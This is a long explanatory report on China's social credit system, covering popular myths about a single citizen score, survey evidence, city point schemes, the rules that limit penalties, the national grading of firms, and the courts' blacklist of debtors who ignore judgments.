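# Population scoring and automated censorship: what is deployed and what people fear

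## What do people fear, and what do the basic terms mean?

Population scoring means giving people a number, or a place on a list, that changes what a government or company lets them do. Automated censorship means using software to find and suppress speech on a state's behalf. Arguments about both usually start with China's *social credit system*, a collection of policies, files and lists that record whether people, firms and government agencies obey laws and pay debts. Many people outside China picture a more dramatic version, in which artificial intelligence (AI) follows every citizen, keeps a running score of their conduct, punishes low scorers and erases whatever they write in protest.

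This picture combines several statements, and some could be true while others are false. Taken apart, it comes to six claims:

1. Every Chinese citizen has a single number that sums up their behaviour.
2. AI watches people, on the street and online, and updates the number.
3. The number decides whether someone can travel, borrow money or get a child into a good school.
4. Political speech lowers the number.
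5. Machines delete dissent from the Chinese internet at once and completely.
6. The same arrangement is coming to democracies, through digital identity or digital money.

Most of these claims would leave evidence if they were true. A national score would have to be stored in a database that officials consult, and a travel ban based on it would need a cut-off. If every banned post were deleted, researchers would never find one still online. The claim about democracies is a forecast, so the evidence on it is indirect and comes from what those countries have built so far and what their laws and courts have allowed.

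### Where the picture came from

China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan in 2014 to build a social credit system by 2020. The plan was ambitious and vague. In *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*, a rebuttal from late 2018, Horsley noted that the national documents did not define "social credit". Private companies, meanwhile, were running real scores. The best known was Sesame Credit, from Alibaba's finance affiliate Ant Financial. Customers opted in to the score, which was based on their shopping as well as their financial history, and those with high scores got perks such as deposit-free rentals. Foreign commentators often cited it as the forerunner of a government score.

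Terminology added to the confusion. Horsley points out that translators often turn the Chinese term for credit reporting into "credit scoring". The government also assigns every company a "social credit code", which is an ID number, not a rating.

Western worry about population scoring slightly predates the television episode that people now associate with it. ChinaFile's *Is Big Data Increasing Beijing's Capacity for Control?*, an online discussion from August 2016, already described an authoritarian government using big data to develop credit scoring. The *Black Mirror* episode "Nosedive" came out that October. Its characters rate one another by phone after every encounter, and the average determines where they can live and whether they can board a flight. The ratings come from friends and strangers, not the government, but headlines soon suggested that China was making the episode real.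 Genia Kostka, a professor of Chinese politics in Berlin, remarked on those headlines in *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, a commentary for MERICS, a German research institute on China.

The claim entered high politics on October 4, 2018, when US Vice President Mike Pence gave a speech in Washington, *On the Administration's Policy toward China* (Pence, 2018). He said China's rulers aimed to have "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life" by 2020, and he called it the "Social Credit Score". As evidence, he quoted a line from what he described as the official blueprint, about making it "hard for the discredited to take a single step". That line threatens heavy penalties but does not mention a score.

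Jokes about social credit followed. According to Vice, a "+15 social credit" image was circulating in Russia in early 2021 and became popular on Instagram, Reddit and YouTube that summer. In the memes, a person gains 15 points for denying the Tiananmen Square crackdown and loses 30 million for calling Taiwan a country. Few viewers can have taken the figures literally, but the joke works only for an audience that already assumes Chinese citizens have a score and that politics affects it.

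Researchers give different reasons why the picture persists. Chenchen Zhang, a political scientist interviewed by Vice, sees an old Western habit of imagining Asia as futuristic, now combined with the idea of China as the authoritarian opposite of liberal democracy. Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School thinks people hold up a largely imagined China as a worst case, either as a warning or for the small comfort that somewhere else is worse. A simpler reason is that much of the repression is real. Chinese internet users do lose their accounts for commemorating Tiananmen. It is unclear whether a score is involved. Brussee argues in *China's social credit system is actually quite boring* that China left the surveillance and repression of dissidents to other programmes.

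The picture still circulates almost unchanged. On September 12, 2026, the website of the Ukrainian television channel 2+2 published Nesterenko's (2026) *Китай, де за вами стежать навіть сміттєві баки* ("China, where even the rubbish bins watch you"), which describes AI cameras, bank transactions and online behaviour feeding one giant database. According to the article, people lose points for jaywalking, long hours of video games, debts and a careless comment, and a low rating automatically blocks train and plane tickets and can keep children out of good schools. It makes four of the six claims in a single paragraph, all in the present tense. Other recent coverage is more careful. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026), a news agency report from November, relays a Chinese legal scholar's warning about what adding AI to the system *could*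 do.

One example of the fear about democracies is Stylman's *Why Digital ID Is The Hill To Die On* (2026), which argues that a government cannot fully control how people spend digital money until it can attach a verified identity to every payment, so stopping digital ID would also stop state-issued digital currency. The essay offers little evidence for this fear. Events in China also strengthen the association. In December 2026, Chinese Human Rights Defenders warned in *China* (2026) that new national rules on digital identity would erode what is left of online anonymity there.

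### What surveys find

Polls in Western countries show clear hostility to scoring, but pollsters have tended to describe the system as it is popularly pictured. SINUS-Institut's *Social Scoring* (2019) reports an online survey of 2,036 people in Germany from January 24 to 29, 2019. The question stated that the Chinese Communist Party wanted to introduce a kind of points system for all areas of life, that it would rate every citizen, and that people with bad ratings could not, for example, buy plane tickets. Asked what they thought of such a system, some 68% called it bad and 17% good. Because the wording presents the first and third claims as settled plans, the result measures how Germans react to the popular picture, not how many already believed it.

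The same respondents were much less hostile to rating itself. 40% liked the idea of being able to give the people around them plus or minus points for friendliness. Their most common worry about a scoring system was wrong ratings (61%), ahead of limits on free speech (45%). The insurer ERGO later asked Germans more directly whether they would like a state social credit system introduced in Germany. In its 2022 survey, 64% rejected the idea, down from 68% in 2019, and about one in five were in favour.

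Little research outside China examines what lies behind these attitudes. Turha, Vrhovec and Bernik (2024), in *State surveillance in the digital age*, found no earlier study of the factors involved. Their own study covers 147 Slovenian social media users recruited through Facebook and Instagram.

The newest Western figures are British and concern digital identity. Ipsos interviewed 1,150 adults online between January 16 and 19, 2026, after the government had dropped its plan to make digital ID mandatory. It found 46% opposed to a digital national identity scheme, up from 32% in July 2025. Asked about identity cards more generally, 40% were opposed, and 48% of those opponents, or roughly one in five of all adults, believed that cards would be the start of a "police state/big brother". The UK Parliament petition *Do not introduce Digital ID cards*, which called such cards a step towards "mass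 surveillance and digital control", drew 2,984,193 signatures.

Opposition is far from universal, however. The Tony Blair Institute's *What Does the UK Public Think About Digital ID?* (2026) disputes the idea that almost everyone in the UK has turned against the scheme. A poll the institute commissioned, reported in Sim's *Has Public Opinion Changed on Digital IDs?*, found 43% in favour, 37% against and 20% undecided among more than 2,000 UK residents. The institute campaigns for digital ID, so its poll should be treated with caution, but Ipsos, which has no such stake, did not find a majority against the scheme either.

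In China, by contrast, the best-known result shows high approval of social credit systems. Kostka surveyed 2,209 Chinese internet users aged 14 to 65 between February and April 2018. She reports in the MERICS commentary that 80% approved somewhat or strongly, 19% neither approved nor disapproved, and 1% disapproved. Wealthier, better-educated and urban people were the most enthusiastic.

These people were probably approving largely of something like a loyalty card. More than 80% said they used a commercial programme, usually Sesame Credit, while only 7% knew they were part of a local government scheme. Even in places that had such a scheme, only 11% knew they belonged to it. Still, Kostka adds in Good Authority's *What do people in China think about ‘social credit’ monitoring?* (2019) that 59% wanted the central government to run a national system, and fewer than 2% wanted private companies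 to.

Approval drops when the questions become concrete. For *What do young Chinese think about social credit?*, Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg (2020) asked 215 university students in mainland China, 227 in Germany and 61 in Taiwan about four specific proposals between December 2018 and April 2019. One was a single score, based on behaviour ranging from prompt payment to sorting rubbish correctly, that would determine privileges such as booking high-speed trains. Between 41% and 57% of the students in mainland China approved of each proposal, compared with at most 19% in Germany.

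The researchers then gave everyone a neutral account of possible benefits and dangers and asked about the single score again. Chinese approval fell from 53% to 29%. Taiwanese opinion did not change and German opinion became slightly more favorable, so being asked twice cannot explain the drop. Rieger and colleagues attributed it mainly to censorship and one-sided coverage, which had hidden the drawbacks. Students are a narrow group, but later research found a similar effect. SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System* reports findings by Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao (2022) that telling people about the system's repressive uses reduced support by 12%. They also found negative portrayals in only 2.8% of 650 state media reports.

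Censorship therefore affects what survey respondents know, and it can also affect what they are willing to say. Truex (2025), in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China*, notes that respondents cannot tell whether the government will see their replies, that some treat a survey like a school exam with a correct answer, and that online panels contain too many young, urban and educated people. Kostka argued that her follow-up interviews were consistent with the survey, which made her confident that people were not hiding their views. This is weak evidence, because someone who is afraid to answer a survey honestly is unlikely to be more open with an interviewer.

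To measure the problem, researchers use a *list experiment*, which splits respondents at random into two groups. One group sees three harmless statements, and the other sees the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support Xi Jinping's leadership". Respondents report only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who accept the sensitive statement, without anyone having to reveal their answer to it. In one study that Truex cites, support for Xi was about 95% when people answered directly and 65–70% in the list experiment. Other studies find a much smaller gap or none.

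No one appears to have run this test on social credit. If the inflation were as large as in that study, Kostka's 80% would fall to somewhere above half, but this is a guess based on a different question that was more dangerous to answer. Party loyalty does not explain the approval in any simple way. Chuncheng Liu (2022) found that Communist Party members were less likely than others to support social credit surveillance and punishment, according to SCCEI's summary of the study, *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?*

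### Lists, scores and classifiers

Much of what people call AI in this field is something simpler, and the proposals that Rieger and colleagues put to students show the range. Under one proposal, anyone phoning a person who had ignored a court order to repay money would first hear a message that the person was on a blacklist. A *blacklist* is a list of named people or firms who lose specified rights or services while they are on it. It needs no score, and a clerk can keep one in a spreadsheet. Chinese rules prescribe ordinary spreadsheets for pooling social credit records, according to Daum and the consultant Kendra Schaefer in Asia Society's *‘The Confusion is a Feature, not a Bug!’*.

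A *score* is a number that sums up facts about a person. In a *rule-based score*, officials write down in advance what each fact is worth. The Chinese city of Rongcheng starts residents at 1,000 points, deducts points for tax evasion and adds points for volunteering. Anyone with the rulebook can check the total by hand.

In a *score learned from data*, software sets the weights instead of a person. Developers give it the records of many past cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers did or did not repay, and it works out which facts went together with which outcome. The result is often a *risk score*, an estimate of how likely a person is to do something. The American FICO credit score, which lenders have used since 1989, is of this type, and its exact formula is secret. Someone with a bad learned score may find that no official can say what produced it, whereas a person blacklisted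 by mistake can show a receipt for the debt, and a resident who is short of points can dispute the rule or the sum.

A *classifier* is a model that sorts items into categories. Another of the students' proposals used one in face recognition cameras that would identify people who broke traffic rules and fine them on the spot. Such a system is clearly AI, but it keeps no running score of citizens.

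Most classifiers work with degrees of certainty, so somebody has to choose a *threshold*, the value above which the system flags a person or a post. Suppose police use software to compare faces in a station with photographs of wanted people. The software rates each resemblance from 0 to 100, and the police set the alarm at 90. A traveller who resembles a suspect and scores 92 is a *false positive*, an innocent case that the system flags. A suspect in a hat who scores 85 is a *false negative*, a real case that the system misses. Lowering the threshold to 80 would catch the suspect in the hat but would also stop more innocent travellers.

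How many more depends on the *base rate*, which is how common what the system is looking for is in the population searched. If 5 of every 100,000 travellers are wanted, the base rate is 0.005%. At a rate that low, even an accurate system can produce mostly false alarms.

*Content moderation* is a platform's removal, labelling or demotion of posts under its own rules or the law, as when a video site takes down spam. *Censorship* is the suppression of speech by a state, or by a company acting on a state's orders, as when a Chinese platform closes an account over a Tiananmen post. The two overlap where a law requires a platform to remove political speech. Both may use the same software, so when a classifier deletes a post, one has to know who wanted it removed to tell which of the two it was.

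## Does China give every citizen a score?

The Chinese government does not keep a number that sums up each citizen's behaviour. *Beijing reins in the social credit system to prevent official abuse*, from the Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology, rejects the idea outright. Table.Media's *Social Credit System* (2025) reported that there was still no comprehensive score when China's leaders issued new guidelines for the social credit system in 2025. However, some Chinese cities score their residents, and some companies score their customers. The government is also building a national grading scheme for firms.

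The word "system" causes some of the confusion. MERICS's *China's Social Credit System in 2021* describes "system of systems" as more accurate. According to MERICS, the idea began in the early 1990s, when officials wanted a way to judge borrowers in the countryside, where many people and small firms had no documented financial history. *Rating Citizens with China's Social Credit System* names Western credit scores such as FICO as the inspiration and dates the official proposal to a Communist Party congress in 2002.

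By 2014, when the State Council published its plan, the project's aims had expanded far beyond lending. The plan cited food and drug scandals, counterfeit goods, tax evasion and academic misconduct that continued despite repeated bans. It also aimed to make government offices more trustworthy. Adam Knight's Leiden dissertation, *Trust is good, control is better*, describes the project as a response to a perceived moral crisis. He finds that the Party's technological vision often did not match what officials managed to build.

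### What exists instead

In a 2024 article, Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas divide China's social credit system into four kinds of system. Stanford's China research centre, SCCEI, summarises the article in *Assessing China’s “National Model” Social Credit System*.

| System | Who runs it | Whom it covers | Learned from data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklists | Courts and regulators | People and firms that have seriously broken the law or disobeyed a court | No |
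| Credit reports | The central bank | People and firms with a financial record | Not the report itself |
| Commercial scores | Technology companies | Customers who sign up | Probably |
| City point schemes | City governments | Every adult in some cities, only volunteers in others | Not where a rulebook fixes the points; otherwise unclear |

The blacklists come closest to the popular fear, because one of them stops people from buying plane tickets. The courts keep that list for people who have refused to comply with a judgment. Daum, writing for the European University Institute, notes that travel limits are essentially unique to this list. Other agencies' lists can still have unexpected effects. For example, a company that sold tainted food may have trouble when it applies to run a securities business.

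The central bank's credit reports reach far more people. In Fujian, a province of roughly 42 million, the bank held records on 32.97 million individuals and 1.99 million firms at the end of June 2026, according to Xinhua's *《福建省社会信用条例》将于9月16日起施行* (2026). Users consult them about 300 million times a year. The People's Bank of China calls this credit reporting a core component of the social credit system, so a person can be in the system merely by having a bank loan. A report describes someone's borrowing and contains no judgment of their character, though a lender may run its contents through a model. China Daily's *Nation to boost data protection efforts* reported that a deputy governor of the bank said in December 2020 that private credit agencies could also collect information beyond bank lending.

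Commercial scores such as Sesame Credit use algorithms to predict whether a customer is creditworthy, so they are the most likely of the four to rely on a model learned from data. They have sometimes been linked to the state's lists. iiab.live's *Social Credit System*, a copy of the Wikipedia article, records that Sesame Credit began deducting points from people who had defaulted on court fines.

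*City point schemes*, local programmes that add and subtract points for residents' behaviour, most resemble the popular picture. According to SCCEI's summary, 19 of about 330 Chinese cities had one. No newer count appears to exist, and a legal scholar writing in October 2026 still said only that the number of cities was limited.

Even these 19 differ a good deal. Xiamen and Fuzhou, two cities in Fujian, have voluntary scores that run up to 1,000. Digital Asia Hub found that Fuzhou gave people 500 points when they signed up and based the rest on their individual records, using what the cities called "big data". Nesta, a British innovation foundation, compared such voluntary city scores to a government loyalty scheme. Residents with 600 points or more could rent bicycles without a deposit, ride the subway at a discount and get quicker service at government offices. Those with lower scores didn't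 get these benefits but faced no direct penalty. Fewer than a third of residents had joined.

Xiamen's score, named after the egret, is still running. Its main use now seems to be paying hospital bills. Patients who sign up get a line of credit, so they don't have to pay a deposit or queue several times to pay. According to Xinhua, 999,000 people had joined by the end of July 2026, with combined credit of just over 1.08 billion yuan. That is about 1,080 yuan (around $150) each.

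### Points in "Meritown"

The best-documented scheme is much stricter. Liu and Rona-Tas studied a county-level city of about a million people in northeast China, which they call "Meritown". They analysed its 2019 rulebook and 45 other policy documents, spent time in three communities and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials between 2019 and 2022. Meritown counts as a national model, and its scheme tracks a wider range of behaviour than any other in China, so it is not typical.

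A local government office runs the scheme, and the mayor and the city's Party secretary jointly supervise it. Every adult has a score linked to their national ID and starts with 1,000 points, which is level A on an eight-level scale from AAA down to D. The scheme has 389 rules, of which 124 reward behaviour and 265 punish it.

Zhao Min, an invented resident, teaches at a public school. She volunteers for 10 hours and gains 2 points, which brings her to 1,002. During the pandemic someone reports her for not wearing a mask, and she loses 10. The city then finds out that she has been tutoring privately in the evenings, which its rules forbid public school teachers to do, and takes off another 20, leaving her with 972. Later she helps with the city's disease control effort, which earns her 100 points at once, and she ends the year on 1,072.

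Suppose Zhao reaches AAA after some years of this and gets a discount on her heating bill. If a court then convicts her of drunk driving, she falls to B whatever her total, because drunk driving is one of 71 "severe" offences that lower a person's level immediately. At level D she would face police monitoring. She can appeal online against a change to her score.

Calculating the scores requires no AI. Agencies such as the traffic police and banks supply some of the data, and staff of village and residential committees report everyday matters such as rubbish disposal. This reporting can be laborious. South China Morning Post's *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, a 2019 report from Rongcheng, describes a 52-year-old "information gatherer" who walked around a village writing down good deeds with pen and paper. A man who spent eight hours putting up a basketball hoop got 2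 points, and another who donated a television worth 3,000 yuan got 30. In the nearby city centre, few people on the street had heard of the scheme, although the government had spent seven years promoting it.

Fixed point values also leave out intent and context, which a court would consider. In Meritown, a resident earns 50 points for 300 hours of volunteer work and loses 50 for abusing a family member, so under the rulebook the volunteering can cancel out the penalty for the abuse.

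Most of what Meritown punishes is already illegal. Liu and Rona-Tas checked the offences against two databases of Chinese law and found that existing laws and regulations covered 66% of them, and 83% of the severe ones. The other third extends the city's authority into moral and social conduct that the law doesn't cover. The scoring system also lets officials change what they punish much faster than a legislature could. They added a deduction for not wearing a mask, for example, and when the city wanted more civic engagement, it created more rewards for volunteering.

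Political behaviour accounts for 25% of the severe offences in the rulebook, the largest share, ahead of economic offences at 20%. About 67% of the political offences involve petitioning, which means taking a grievance to a government office. Petitioning is legal in China, but local officials often discourage it because complaints can make them look bad. So the popular belief that political speech lowers a person's score is partly true in Meritown, although the rules are aimed mainly at people who complain to the authorities and much less at those who post opinions online.

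The scheme is also harder on some groups than on others. Rural residents face 28% of the penalties and get 6% of the reward opportunities, compared with 12% and 48% for urban residents. Much of the scheme's detail amounts to a staff appraisal for government employees, although outsiders imagine it as a way to control dissidents. These employees have more ways to reach AAA, but the city also watches them more closely. They can lose points for playing cards at work or being rude to a member of the public. They must also earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 only volunteering has counted towards these.

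These percentages all describe rules and do not show how often the city applied each one, so a rarely used penalty for petitioning counts as much as a deduction officials make every day.

### How Beijing limited the penalties

The central government has spent years trying to restrain local schemes. In 2019 Lian Weiliang, vice-chairman of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency that coordinates the social credit system, told reporters that cities could use scores to reward people but must not use low scores to deny anyone basic public services or legal rights. He admitted that some regions had used "inappropriate punishment measures" but said the authorities had since corrected them, the South China Morning Post reported.

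The correction was less complete than Lian implied. That December, *China Urgently Needs Standardized Punishments for Credit Violations* (2019), an editorial in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, noted recent criticism of local governments for abusing credit punishments. According to China Daily, the State Council decided a year later that penalties must follow the law and be in proportion to the offence, and that the government needed to define bad faith more clearly. The guidelines of March 2025 repeated that penalties must have a legal basis. Under them, according to Interesse's *China’s Social Credit System Raises Stakes for Dishonest Businesses*, no authority may blacklist someone or cut off public resources without an explicit basis in law or regulation.

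In March 2026 the NDRC and the central bank went further and issued a national list of permitted penalties. A November editorial by the financial news outlet Yicai argues that the list, which looks like a crackdown, is really meant to stop local governments and departments from widening penalties on their own, and to keep one lapse from following someone for life. New rules on credit repair, the procedure for clearing a record, took effect in April. Four rounds of similar instructions in seven years suggest that local officials were slow to comply.

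China now has a national list of rewards as well. Yicai reports that it covers 25 kinds of trustworthy people and organisations and sets out more than 200 benefits, including fewer inspections, easier air travel and membership perks on internet platforms. Government departments decide who qualifies in each field, such as tax or customs, without requiring a particular overall score.

### The law that has not passed

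These limits come from guidelines, lists and departmental rules because China still has no national social credit law. The legislature first included research on such a law in its plans in 2018, and officials wrote a draft for internal review in 2020, according to 9DASHLINE's *What's new about China's new (draft) social credit law?*. The NDRC published a draft on November 14, 2022, to bring the scattered initiatives under common rules, and gave the public a month to comment. Table.Media (2022) judged that this draft was at an early stage and that many passages read more like a policy document than a law.

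Progress since then has been slow. In September 2023 the legislature's standing committee put the law in the second tier of its five-year legislative plan, which is for bills to be submitted "when the conditions become ripe". NPC Observer, a website that follows Chinese legislation, says such plans are not binding. Its page on the bill, *Social Credit System Development Law*, still listed it as "not yet enacted" in January 2026. The standing committee's legislative plan for 2026, revised in April, names 15 bills for further review, 19 for a first reading and a longer list in preparation. The social credit law is not among them. The committee's current term runs until 2028.

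Provinces and cities have passed their own regulations. Fujian's took effect on September 16, 2026. Shenzhen's defines social credit as compliance with legal obligations and performance of contracts, which is much narrower than the general goodness the phrase suggests in English.

The main national document is therefore still the set of guidelines that the Party and government leadership issued on March 31, 2025. China's State Council described the aim as a unified national market with fair competition. The guidelines' 23 measures cover government agencies, firms, social organisations and individuals. They call for a credit system for individuals and for structured credit evaluation of professionals in fields such as finance, healthcare and education. They also strictly prohibit using private personal information, or information unrelated to credit, in credit evaluations, as MLex (2025) reported.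 The measures do not create a general citizen score, but a doctor or a teacher could face a formal rating at work.

### Firms are the main target

Most of the new measures concern business. The 2025 guidelines call for more blacklists in property, internet services, recruitment and long-term energy contracts, and firms on them may lose subsidies, tax breaks or permission to issue shares and bonds. Trivium China (2020), in a report for a commission of the US Congress, had already described the basic mechanism, in which government agencies pool their records on each company and use them to restrict the market access of firms that break rules and reward firms that comply.

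China is introducing a national grade for firms, not for citizens. On March 29, 2026, the State Council's general office issued a plan for evaluating firms. *Implementation Plan for Establishing a Comprehensive Evaluation System for Enterprise Credit Status* (Backer, 2026) reproduces the plan with an English translation. Under the plan, government departments assess whether a firm obeys laws and regulations, mainly for their own use. Private credit agencies assess whether it is likely to default, and they sell the results to lenders and business partners.

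The government evaluation normally produces a grade from A to D. A department may use points, but it must state which range corresponds to each grade. The NDRC gives every firm an overall grade, and the ministry or regulator for each industry adds its own. A firm with a D overall cannot get an A from its industry regulator, so a food company with a terrible tax record could not earn the top grade even if its food safety was excellent. Regulators use the grades to decide how closely to supervise a firm and consider them when awarding subsidies.

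The plan contains several safeguards for firms. Departments must publish the evaluation rules and reassess each firm at least once a year. A firm can look up its grade and object to it, and the department must correct any mistakes it confirms. Officials may not use grades to keep outside competitors out of a local market or to reduce public services to which a firm is legally entitled. Industry regulators have until the end of 2026 to eliminate firm evaluations that local governments set up without following national rules.

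Backer expects technology, including some automated decision-making, to drive data collection and scoring. This may happen, but the plan's twelve articles do not mention AI, and the state's more immediate problem is incompatible records. People's Daily's *近66亿条信用信息带来什么* (2026) reports nearly 6.6 billion credit records. Yet Legal Daily's *《经营主体信用监管标准体系研究报告（2026蓝皮书）》正式发布* (2026), an article on an official study of how firms are evaluated, reports that China has 1,038 published credit standards and that gaps between them still make it hard for agencies to share information or recognise one another's results. If the government has trouble combining its files on companies, it is far from producing a single live score for each of more than a billion people.

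### Fragmented, but also vague

Researchers who have read the documents mostly agree on these facts but disagree about how reassuring they are. Daum, Horsley and Brussee stress that the system is fragmented and mostly enforces existing laws. Daum doubts that it even qualifies as "social credit" in the sense its foreign critics use. On this reading, the blacklists and gradings are an attempt to get people and companies to obey regulations they have long ignored, in a country where enforcement has been weak.

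Critics reply that a system can give officials too much power without a national score. In *Rule of Trust*, Chen, Lin and Liu also set out to correct myths in the international media, but they warn about how the system's parts work together. Agencies gather and share information, label someone untrustworthy and then punish that person jointly. Officials have room to decide what breaches "trust" because the word has no precise meaning. A person can also face consequences from agencies unconnected to the original offence. The project has had backing from China's top leadership. Minxin Pei notes in China Leadership Monitor that a reform group chaired by Xi Jinping discussed its key documents at four or more meetings in 2016.

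The evidence from Meritown partly supports both sides. Two thirds of its offences concern ordinary legal compliance, as Daum and the others would expect. But its rules on petitioning use points to discourage something the law allows, and Liu and Rona-Tas found many indicators so vague that local officials could interpret them as they liked. The central government's repeated orders to stop abuses are probably the best evidence that the critics' concern is justified. The critics' case is weaker on scale, since most Chinese cities have no point scheme.

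### What adding AI could change

Lin Jianxing, a doctoral candidate at Sichuan University's law school, published a warning about AI and social ratings in the *Journal of Sichuan Normal University* in October 2026. The South China Morning Post reported on the article, and IANS summarised that report. Lin is concerned with ratings that would combine people's online and offline activity, estimate the risk they pose and predict what they will do next. Meritown's rulebook, by contrast, only adds up what residents have already done.

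Lin also sees benefits. A platform in Anhui province, for example, combines government databases to identify people on low incomes so that they can receive welfare. But bad data or a badly designed model could rate people unfairly, and nobody might be able to explain the result. He argues that without strict limits on data, a tool for managing risk could become one for watching behaviour. He also points out that a rating may appear to leave people's legal rights untouched but still affect how hospitals, lenders and government programmes treat them. Such a rating is difficult to challenge because there may be no formal decision to appeal.

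The article is a warning about what ratings could become, and the Anhui platform does not score anyone's conduct. But ratings and platforms like Anhui's are becoming easier to combine. In 2025 the State Council called for gradually introducing AI into government services, and an official who wanted to rate residents from their data would no longer need a villager to collect it with pen and paper.

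## Who is on China's blacklists, and how do they get off?

The Chinese blacklist that most affects daily life is the courts' list of *judgment defaulters*, people and organisations listed for failing to comply with a ruling, usually an order to pay. Tax offices, market regulators and other agencies keep their own lists, which mainly affect businesses.

### From a ruling to a refused ticket

Suppose a shop owner named Wang Lei owes a supplier 200,000 yuan (about $28,000). The supplier sues and wins, but Wang ignores the court's deadline to pay. The supplier then asks the court to enforce the judgment. The court sends Wang a notice ordering him to pay and declare his property, and warning him that he could be put on the list.

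Court staff also look for his assets. They work with more than 10 government agencies, including the police, the central bank and the civil aviation authority, to trace debtors and property, according to *China courts step up enforcement, punish thousands for defying rulings* (Cao, 2026).

If Wang can pay but doesn't, the court can blacklist him. The Supreme People's Court issued the rules in 2013 and revised them in 2017. Other grounds include hiding property, forging evidence and failing to declare assets honestly. The supplier can ask for the listing or the court can act on its own, and the president of the court signs the decision. The court then puts Wang's name and identification details online, where anyone can look him up. China Daily's *China sees first decline in noncompliance with court rulings in a decade* (2025) reports that the Supreme People's Court intends this publicity to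 push debtors into complying.

The travel ban comes from a separate order that limits spending. Under it, Wang may not fly, take the fastest trains or sit in first class on other high-speed trains, though he can still take an ordinary train. He also may not stay in starred hotels, play golf, go on holiday, buy property, buy a car he doesn't need for his business, or send his children to expensive private schools.

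Enforcing the travel ban requires very little technology. Chinese travellers must give an identity number to book a flight or a high-speed train. The booking system checks the number against a list from the courts and refuses the sale if it finds a match. A judge has already decided to restrict Wang because of something he did or failed to do, so the software doesn't score his trustworthiness or predict his behaviour. If the system produces a wrong result, the mistake will usually be in the court's decision or in an outdated record.

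By the end of 2018, China's National Public Credit Information Centre had counted about 17.5 million refused attempts to buy air tickets and 5.5 million refused attempts to buy high-speed train tickets. One person could account for several of these refusals.

### How many people are listed

The Financial Times reported in December 2023 that 8.54 million people were on the list, most of them between 18 and 59. That is well under 1% of China's population. Courts have since removed more entries than they have added.

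| Period | Entries added | Entries removed through credit repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.457 million | 2.821 million |
| 2025 | 2.340 million | 2.670 million |
| January to June 2025 (included above) | 1.033 million | 1.116 million |

All these figures come from the Supreme People's Court. GMT8 Press' *Strictly distinguish between dishonest and incapable persons subject to enforcement* reports the 2024 figures, when additions fell by 23.4% and removals rose by 35.4%. A state television report, *最高法:保持对失信行为高压态势 去年追究拒不执行判决、裁定罪4461人* (奚, 2026), gives the full-year figures for 2025, and GMT8 Press' *Supreme Court* (2025) gives those for the first half of that year. The 2025 totals count entries, so someone with three unpaid judgments may be counted three times.

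The court's president, Zhang Jun, said in his March 2026 work report to the national legislature that the number of people on the list fell by 5.2% in 2025, after its first ever fall in 2024. There does not seem to be a comparable figure for 2026 yet. The court's main data for the first half of 2026, published in July, cover enforcement cases but don't include the number of listings.

Much of the fall in listings probably comes from a change in whom the courts choose to list. The court's other figures show that courts accepted 5.312 million first-time enforcement cases in the first half of 2025, 13.62% more than a year earlier, and 5.838 million in the first half of 2026, another 9.9% more. Creditors were therefore asking courts to enforce rulings more often while courts were listing fewer debtors, which casts doubt on China Daily's headline presenting the 2024 fall as a decline in noncompliance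 with court rulings. Compliance may still have improved somewhat, since Zhang reported that the share of civil rulings that people obeyed without enforcement rose by 2.7 percentage points in 2025.

### People who will not pay and people who cannot

Since 2024 the Supreme People's Court has told judges to list only "untrustworthy" debtors, who can pay but don't, or who resist enforcement. Judges should not list "incapable" debtors, who have completely lost the ability to pay and have no property to seize, as confirmed by a court check. Courts can allow a grace period before listing debtors who are willing to pay and may be able to later.

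In one case from Zhang's report, a creditor asked a court in Anhui province to enforce a debt against a food supply company. The court thought the company might recover, so it arranged a settlement and let the company keep trading. The company repaid 9 million yuan on schedule. If the court had blacklisted the company and frozen its business, the creditor might have got much less.

The distinction is harder to apply when a debtor's money is hard to trace. A debtor with an empty bank account may be ruined, or may have moved everything into a cousin's name. Zhang's report also describes a man who persuaded a court to suspend his spending limits by claiming to need medical treatment, then went abroad to gamble and was later prosecuted. Courts convicted 4,461 people in 2025 of refusing to carry out a judgment, far fewer than the 2.34 million new entries on the list.

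Debtors who cannot pay still owe the money even if they stay off the list, and a court can impose the spending limits without listing them. In many countries they could seek relief through bankruptcy, but in China personal bankruptcy exists only in local trials. The first person to go through personal bankruptcy liquidation in Shenzhen had their remaining debts cancelled after four years of supervision. A similar scheme in Xiamen took up 11 cases in its first four months.

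### Does listing make people pay?

The Supreme People's Court says that pressure from the list has led 18.85 million debtors to pay or otherwise comply since the list began. The figure has no comparison group, and some of these people would have paid anyway, when a court found their savings or when they sold a flat. To measure the list's effect, researchers would need to compare listed debtors with similar people whom the courts did not list. The recent change in policy could make this possible if some courts adopted it earlier than others.

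National totals are weak evidence of whether the blacklist makes debtors pay. In the first half of 2025, when courts were already listing fewer people, they fully completed 41.96% of first-time enforcement cases and recovered 54.38% of the money. A year later, the figures were 40.86% and 51.14%. The decline could have occurred because a weaker threat of listing made debtors less willing to pay, or because a growing caseload included more people with nothing left.

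Blacklisting debtors could plausibly backfire. A salesman who can't fly to see customers, or a shop owner whose listing puts off suppliers, may earn less and so repay less. The court's move towards grace periods suggests that it takes this possibility seriously.

Blacklisting can also affect a debtor's family. The school rule applies only to expensive private schools, but in July 2018 Chinese media reported that a university had warned a student in Zhejiang province that it might not admit him because his father was on the list. The father had ignored a debt of about 200,000 yuan to a bank, but he paid it quickly once his son's place was at risk.

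Many creditors are owed wages or child support, and courts recovered about 45.9 billion yuan in these and similar cases in 2025. If the list does make debtors pay, abolishing it would hurt these creditors and their families.

### Getting off the court list

The court should delete Wang's entry within three working days if he pays what he owes, if the supplier asks for the deletion in writing and the court agrees, or if the court has closed the enforcement case and two later searches find no property. A debtor who hid assets or resisted enforcement normally stays on the list for two years, and courts can extend this by one to three years for violence or repeated offences.

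If a court lists someone by mistake, that person can ask it in writing for a correction. The court has 15 days to decide. If it refuses, the person has 10 days to apply to the next higher court, which also has 15 days to decide. The listing stays in force throughout, so the person might be unable to fly for weeks even if both courts meet their deadlines.

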